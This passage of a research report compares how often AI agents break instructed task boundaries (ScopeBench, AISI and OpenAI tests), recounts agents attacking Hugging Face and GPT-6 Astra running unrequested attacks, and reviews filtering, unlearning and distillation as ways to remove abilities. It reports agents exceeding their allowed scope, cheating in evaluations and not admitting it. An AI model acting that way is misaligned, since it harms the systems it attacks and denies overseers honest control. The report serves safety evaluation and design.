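| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 86.7% | 36% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 75.6% | 36% |

A more capable model does not always stray more from its instructions. Opus 4.8 was 10 points more capable than Sonnet 4.6, but it broke its instructions in 30% of runs, compared with about 66% for Sonnet. The gap in adherence was 35.6 points, and the confidence intervals for the two rates don't overlap.

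The seven models other than Opus seem to support that idea. Their adherence falls almost steadily as capability rises, from 87% and 76% for the two weakest to 34% for Sonnet. But a model can stay within a boundary because it never gets far enough to cross it. Trinity succeeded in only 12.2% of runs when it was free to do anything, so its high adherence is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more capable.

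The last column roughly corrects for differences in capability by showing the share of its success rate that each model kept when given a boundary. A model unaffected by the boundary would keep 100%. Trinity kept 36% of its small success rate, while Opus kept only 12% of its much larger one. Among the seven models other than Opus, this share has no obvious relationship to capability, so much of the apparent trend may come from weak models being unable to reach the boundary. The estimates for Trinity and Nemotron are very uncertain, because each submitted the hidden text in only 8 of 180 runs with a boundary. The share also leaves out agents that crossed the boundary without submitting anything.

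The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach a goal. Every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI suggests that the details of training, including training in how to behave, matter a great deal.

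An owner therefore doesn't need a weaker model to get better behaviour, but also can't predict adherence from a capability score. AISI also warns that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if it cheats no more often.

### How much success a sentence can suppress

Opus 4.8 submitted the hidden text in 9.4% of runs when its instructions included the boundary, 71.7 percentage points less often than when they didn't. The model, tools, simulated service and goal were the same in both conditions. The boundary was only a few sentences long, but adding it made a larger difference than almost any that researchers have found between ordinary scaffolds.

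Opus looked weak under the narrow task instruction because it usually followed it. The more reliably a model follows such an instruction, the less a tester can learn about its ability while the instruction is in place.

More formal wording didn't reliably help. Averaged over the eight models, the violation rate differed by 0.4 points between the casual and formal versions. Opus 4.8's rate was 11 points higher with the casual instructions, while Qwen's was 8 points higher with the formal ones. With 30 tasks, the differences for single models could easily be due to chance. Caldwell and colleagues advise owners to state limits clearly but not to treat formal wording as a substitute for containment and monitoring.

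The reminders in Lei and colleagues' study had much larger effects, possibly because they came immediately before the model's reply. But those agents were answering single questions, and neither study tested the same reminder during a long run with tools.

### Events in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

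METR also found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were accidentally impossible. ScopeBench's dead ends are therefore less artificial than they may seem. People who set thousands of tasks will sometimes set one with no permitted solution.

In September, AISI reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra took unrequested hostile actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards turned off, Astra completed an attack outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

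The same two models ranked in the opposite order in a test by OpenAI, the model's developer. OpenAI gave them hard or impossible tasks without its production safeguards and checked whether they went beyond the permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

The results may differ partly because the tests counted different things. AISI's 29.2% counts completed attacks, so it depends on ability as well as propensity, and a weaker model might try as often but finish less often. This can't be the full explanation, since AISI also saw a higher rate of unsanctioned activity from Astra in general. OpenAI's test may also have covered situations too similar to those its training had addressed. OpenAI built the test from what it had learned in the Hugging Face incident, and a model could learn to avoid that kind of mistake without becoming reliable in other situations.

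OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results, and AISI considers it the main limitation of its own. Because two careful tests gave such different results, an owner shouldn't assume that a low violation rate in one setting will hold in others. Some of Astra's attacks continued after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit, so unclear wording doesn't explain all of them.

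### An interpretability agent with no outside users

An interpretability agent that works through a list of features has no customers to send it off-topic questions, so most of the failures in Lei and colleagues' study couldn't happen to it in the same way. Staff could still give it other work. An agent such as InterpAgent also constantly reads example texts and outputs from the model under study, and some of that text might look like a request. Lei and colleagues tested questions from users, so their failure rates don't measure how often an agent would act on a sentence in its data.

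The ScopeBench results carry over better, because the pressure on those agents came from their goal, not from anyone trying to mislead them. An interpretability agent can face similar pressure if it has to produce a high-scoring explanation for a feature that has no simple one. It could make up test results, change the scoring code, or search for an answer in files it has no permission to read. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gives AI safety research as an example.

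The rates probably don't carry over to interpretability work. ScopeBench asks models to attack a system within limits, which puts the forbidden actions close to the permitted ones. An agent describing features rarely comes that close to a forbidden action. But breaking the rules of an interpretability job may take much less skill than breaking into a web service. An agent with a Python tool might only have to change one line of code, so a lack of skill would protect the owner less than it did with Trinity.

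*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to this one. It placed GPT-5 and three Claude models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company, and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. But sabotage means failing to do the assigned work properly, which is different from leaving a narrow frame to do something beyond that work. An agent could describe every feature honestly and still read files it should have left alone.

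A direct test would run the actual interpretability agent, with its own prompts, tools and data, on jobs that include a harmless boundary. The boundary might be a folder of dummy files that the instructions place off limits, or a rule against editing the scoring code. Some features should have a clear explanation and others none, so that the test covers both ordinary work and dead ends. The testers would need to measure:

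- how often the agent can cross the boundary when its instructions allow it
- how often it tries to cross when its instructions forbid it, including attempts that software blocks
- how well it does the assigned work in each case

Unless testers also measure whether the agent is able to violate the instruction, a low violation rate could mean either that it obeyed or that it didn't know how to do otherwise. They should also measure how much of the assigned work it completes, because otherwise an agent that refused nearly everything would look safest, like the models that stopped answering on-topic questions after a reminder. Testers should read the record of actions rather than rely on the agent's account. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

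A test without violations is strong evidence only if it includes a great many runs. Suppose the agent never tries to cross the boundary in 180 runs, the number each model had with a boundary in ScopeBench. If the runs are independent, the testers could be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1.65% per run. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 features to describe, one per run, could still commit about 165 violations. To bring the expected number below one, the testers would need about 30,000 runs without a violation, and the real jobs would have to resemble the test. If software can enforce a limit, such as which folders the agent can open, the owner would do better to enforce it that way than to pay for the runs.

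## Whether removing ability from the weights does better

Limits in a scaffold, whether software enforces them or the model merely follows them, leave L(M, S) as it was. To lower it, somebody has to change the model or use a different one. There are four main ways to do this:

- *Data filtering* leaves text about a dangerous topic out of the training data, so the model has little chance to learn it.
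- *Unlearning* gives a finished model further training that makes it do badly on the topic while preserving its other abilities.
- *Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has been through unlearning, its outputs no longer demonstrate the unwanted ability, so the student has nothing to copy.
- The owner can also choose a weaker or more specialized backbone that never had the ability.

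If S includes fine-tuning, a low score after any of these methods isn't enough to establish whether the ability is gone. That depends on how much training it takes to bring the ability back.

### Leaving dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text related to biological weapons and some without. Their filter flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser version used a small classifier to put some harmless ones back late in training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

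The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the topic, with no observed loss on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, quickly wore off even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

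The attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the public dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000. But once someone has assembled such a dataset, others can copy it.

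The models were also weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored about 50% on the standard four-choice test, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore relied on harder versions of the test, which excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. These versions still measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a dangerous project.

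### Two models with the same outputs

Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, but it tends to be shallow. Lee, Foote and colleagues show why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

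When the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster. They had also trained a student with random initial weights to copy the same English-only teacher. This student learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The two copies were too similar for a tester to tell them apart from their outputs alone, but the formerly bilingual one still had most of what it needed for Korean in its weights.

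A developer rarely has a teacher model that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore made a teacher by ordinary unlearning and trained a student, starting from random weights, to copy it. The students were far harder to retrain in the unwanted ability than the teachers were, and in some cases nearly as hard as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Each weight w becomes

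w′ = (1 − α)w + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (almost nothing left of the old weights). The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged one. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to restore but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result matched retraining on perfectly filtered data at 60–80% of the computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check all of it.

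The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. The method made dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little data, 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

### The price of relearning

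Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directly compared how hard it is to relearn removed knowledge. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology. Besides filtering and unlearning, they tested *gradient masking*, which lets the biology articles change only a small, designated part of the network. The developer sets that part to zero after training. The table shows how much biology text it took to bring each model to the level of one trained on everything.

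| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The full training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology after filtering or masking therefore took more than 60% of that amount, which is close to teaching it the subject again. Restoring it after unlearning took about 10% of the original amount.

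In a newer study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

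Restoring medical knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much text after this fine filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The advantage of filtering over unlearning depends heavily on how well the filter works. As the models grew, the text needed to undo filtering shrank relative to the computation spent on training them. That ratio fell even faster for unlearning, so filtering remained harder to undo, but all of these models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

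### Knowledge from a search tool

A model can use a fact it never learned if the fact is in its context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

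If an agent built on a filtered model can search the web, it can find such text without anyone's help and gain the knowledge it lacked. Filtering may therefore lower L(M, S) a lot when S contains no outside documents but hardly at all when S contains a good search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could look the answer up directly, so the model would add little. This is reassuring when a user wants a single fact, but less so when an agent works unattended, because the worry then is what the agent itself might do with the information. The test doesn't show how much search would help such an agent, because its questions were deliberately trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A long project may require an agent to find many sources, notice which are wrong, and combine them, and a filtered model might still do this badly.

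An owner who relies on filtering therefore also needs a scaffold that controls what the agent can read, such as a container with no network connection.

### Skills that interpretability shares with other research

The experiments so far removed subjects, such as biology, medicine and Korean. An owner who wants an agent that can do interpretability but not other AI research has a harder problem, because the two require many of the same skills. Explaining part of a network requires knowing how such networks are built, writing code that reads and alters their internal activity, and designing experiments that could disprove the explanation. Making the next model more capable requires all of this too. A tutorial on recording a network's activity during training is useful for both, so a filter would have to keep it for both or remove it for both.

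Even separate subjects overlap somewhat. In the Wikipedia experiment, leaving out biology articles made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Leaving out articles on those subjects as well made it even worse at biology, but also did more damage to its ability in those subjects. Rathi and Radford saw a slight loss in biology when they filtered out medicine, and none in more distant fields. They call filtering "a blunt instrument", partly because their classifier selects text about a topic, which may not be the text that gives a model the ability.

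O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They note that it has not reliably prevented tendencies such as writing toxic text, which need no precise knowledge. Skill at programming and experimental design fits neither description well, but it probably comes from far more of the data than facts about particular viruses do.

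The closest thing to a test on skills is another experiment by Lee and colleagues, who tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. One unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the operations it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to lose. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%. So unlearning can separate closely related skills to some extent, though how well depends on the method.

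A scaffold could undo some of this separation. A model that can add can also multiply whole numbers if a program has it add repeatedly, much as a model that can look up single links can find a route when a program organizes the search. Similarly, if an agent keeps the ability to write code, run experiments and interpret the results, a new scaffold might arrange those steps into a research project that its developer thought the model could no longer do. None of these experiments tried to remove AI research skills while preserving interpretability, so it is unknown how much of one would survive the loss of the other.

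### Interpretability with a weaker backbone

Choosing a weaker backbone lowers all skills together, so they don't need to be separated. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tests an agent called HyVE with four backbones, and its results can be used to estimate how much interpretability work would suffer.

HyVE explains *circuits*, groups of components in a network that together perform a task. For each component, it records observations, proposes what the component does, and writes code to test the proposal by altering the component. The evaluation uses 84 small networks, with 163 components in all, that the benchmark's makers trained to follow known programs. One program computes what fraction of the symbols so far were an "x". The correct answers come from these programs, so the agent can't just recall a published explanation. All scores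 run from 0 to 1.

| What the score measures | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a component's role from five labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Describing what a component does | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Working out the task of the whole circuit | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Writing code that runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

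Always choosing the most common label would score 0.44, so Qwen, the weakest backbone, is less competitive on the labels than it looks. On the descriptions, which are what an interpretability researcher would use, it scored at most about half as well as the others. It identified the task of only a quarter of the circuits, compared with 83% for Gemini. An owner who chose Qwen for safety would get much less of the work done.

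Qwen-3-Coder is also specialized, but in programming, the skill that an owner worried about AI research might most want to leave out of a model. Its code ran without errors more often than GPT-5.4's, but its explanations were much worse, so skill at writing code that runs was evidently not enough to produce good explanations. Human raters found that it often started from a valid observation and added details that the observation didn't support.

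The stronger backbones didn't rank consistently either. In another test, on ten components of Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini tended to mistake components whose activity only correlated with the right answer for components that produced it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the result suggests that a single benchmark isn't enough for choosing a backbone.

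Haklay and colleagues give further reasons for caution, especially about tests based on published research. Their backbone could list the components of one well-known circuit and their functions without running any experiments, but its output when working as an agent never mentioned recognizing the circuit. A comparison on such a circuit could therefore favor the backbone that has memorized more papers. It would also be a misleading test of filtering, because removing those papers from the training data might lower the score without making the model any worse at studying a new circuit.

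Besides memory, the agent used the results of its experiments at least to some degree. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into those results, the agent's accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture.

The published answers may be wrong. Earlier researchers described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 new texts, it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. A backbone that described this component more accurately than those researchers did might have lost marks for it.

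A small specialized model can be enough for narrower jobs. Rathi and Radford trained two small models, with 122 million weights in total, to mark medical words for their filter. Together they scored 0.88 out of a possible 1, while a general-purpose model with 395 million weights scored 0.81. An owner who only needs to sort a network's features into known categories could perhaps use something similar. Such a model couldn't explain an unfamiliar feature, but it would also have few other uses for anyone who stole it.

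### Changing the weights or the scaffold

How useful each method is also depends on who can use it. Only the developer can filter the training data, and unlearning and distillation require access to the weights. An agent's owner who rents a commercial model over the internet usually controls neither the training data nor the weights, and so can change only the scaffold or the choice of backbone.

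| Measure | What it costs | Does it go with the weights? | How the ability could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | A new training run, and some loss in related subjects | Yes | Extensive fine-tuning, or documents in the context |
| Unlearning | A little further training | Yes, but it is easy to undo | A short period of fine-tuning |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Much of the cost of a new training run | Yes | Longer fine-tuning, and probably documents in the context |
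| A weaker backbone | Worse results on the assigned job | Yes | A better scaffold or further training, up to a point |
| Enforced scaffold limits | Usually a few changes to software | No | Moving the model, or a fault in the software |

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the scaffold's limits, but the effects of filtering remain. The thief then has to find the missing knowledge and either train the model on it or supply it in the context. This might stop someone with little money or expertise, but a well-funded group could probably afford it.

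Inside a secure system, the scaffold is more precise than a filter. Removing the network connection stops the agent from sending files out without affecting its work on local files. To do the same, a filter would have to remove a trivial skill that the agent may need elsewhere. Removing the connection also blocks any plan that depends on it, including plans nobody anticipated, whereas a filter covers only the subjects its designers thought of.

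The methods can also be combined to offset each other's weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model it keeps on its own servers, store that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. The filtered knowledge would be an affordance, which the company could grant or withdraw without retraining the model. A thief who took the weights but not the database would get a model that still had to learn the subject. This approach does not work for shared skills such as programming and experimental design, because the interpretability agent needs them in its weights to do its job.
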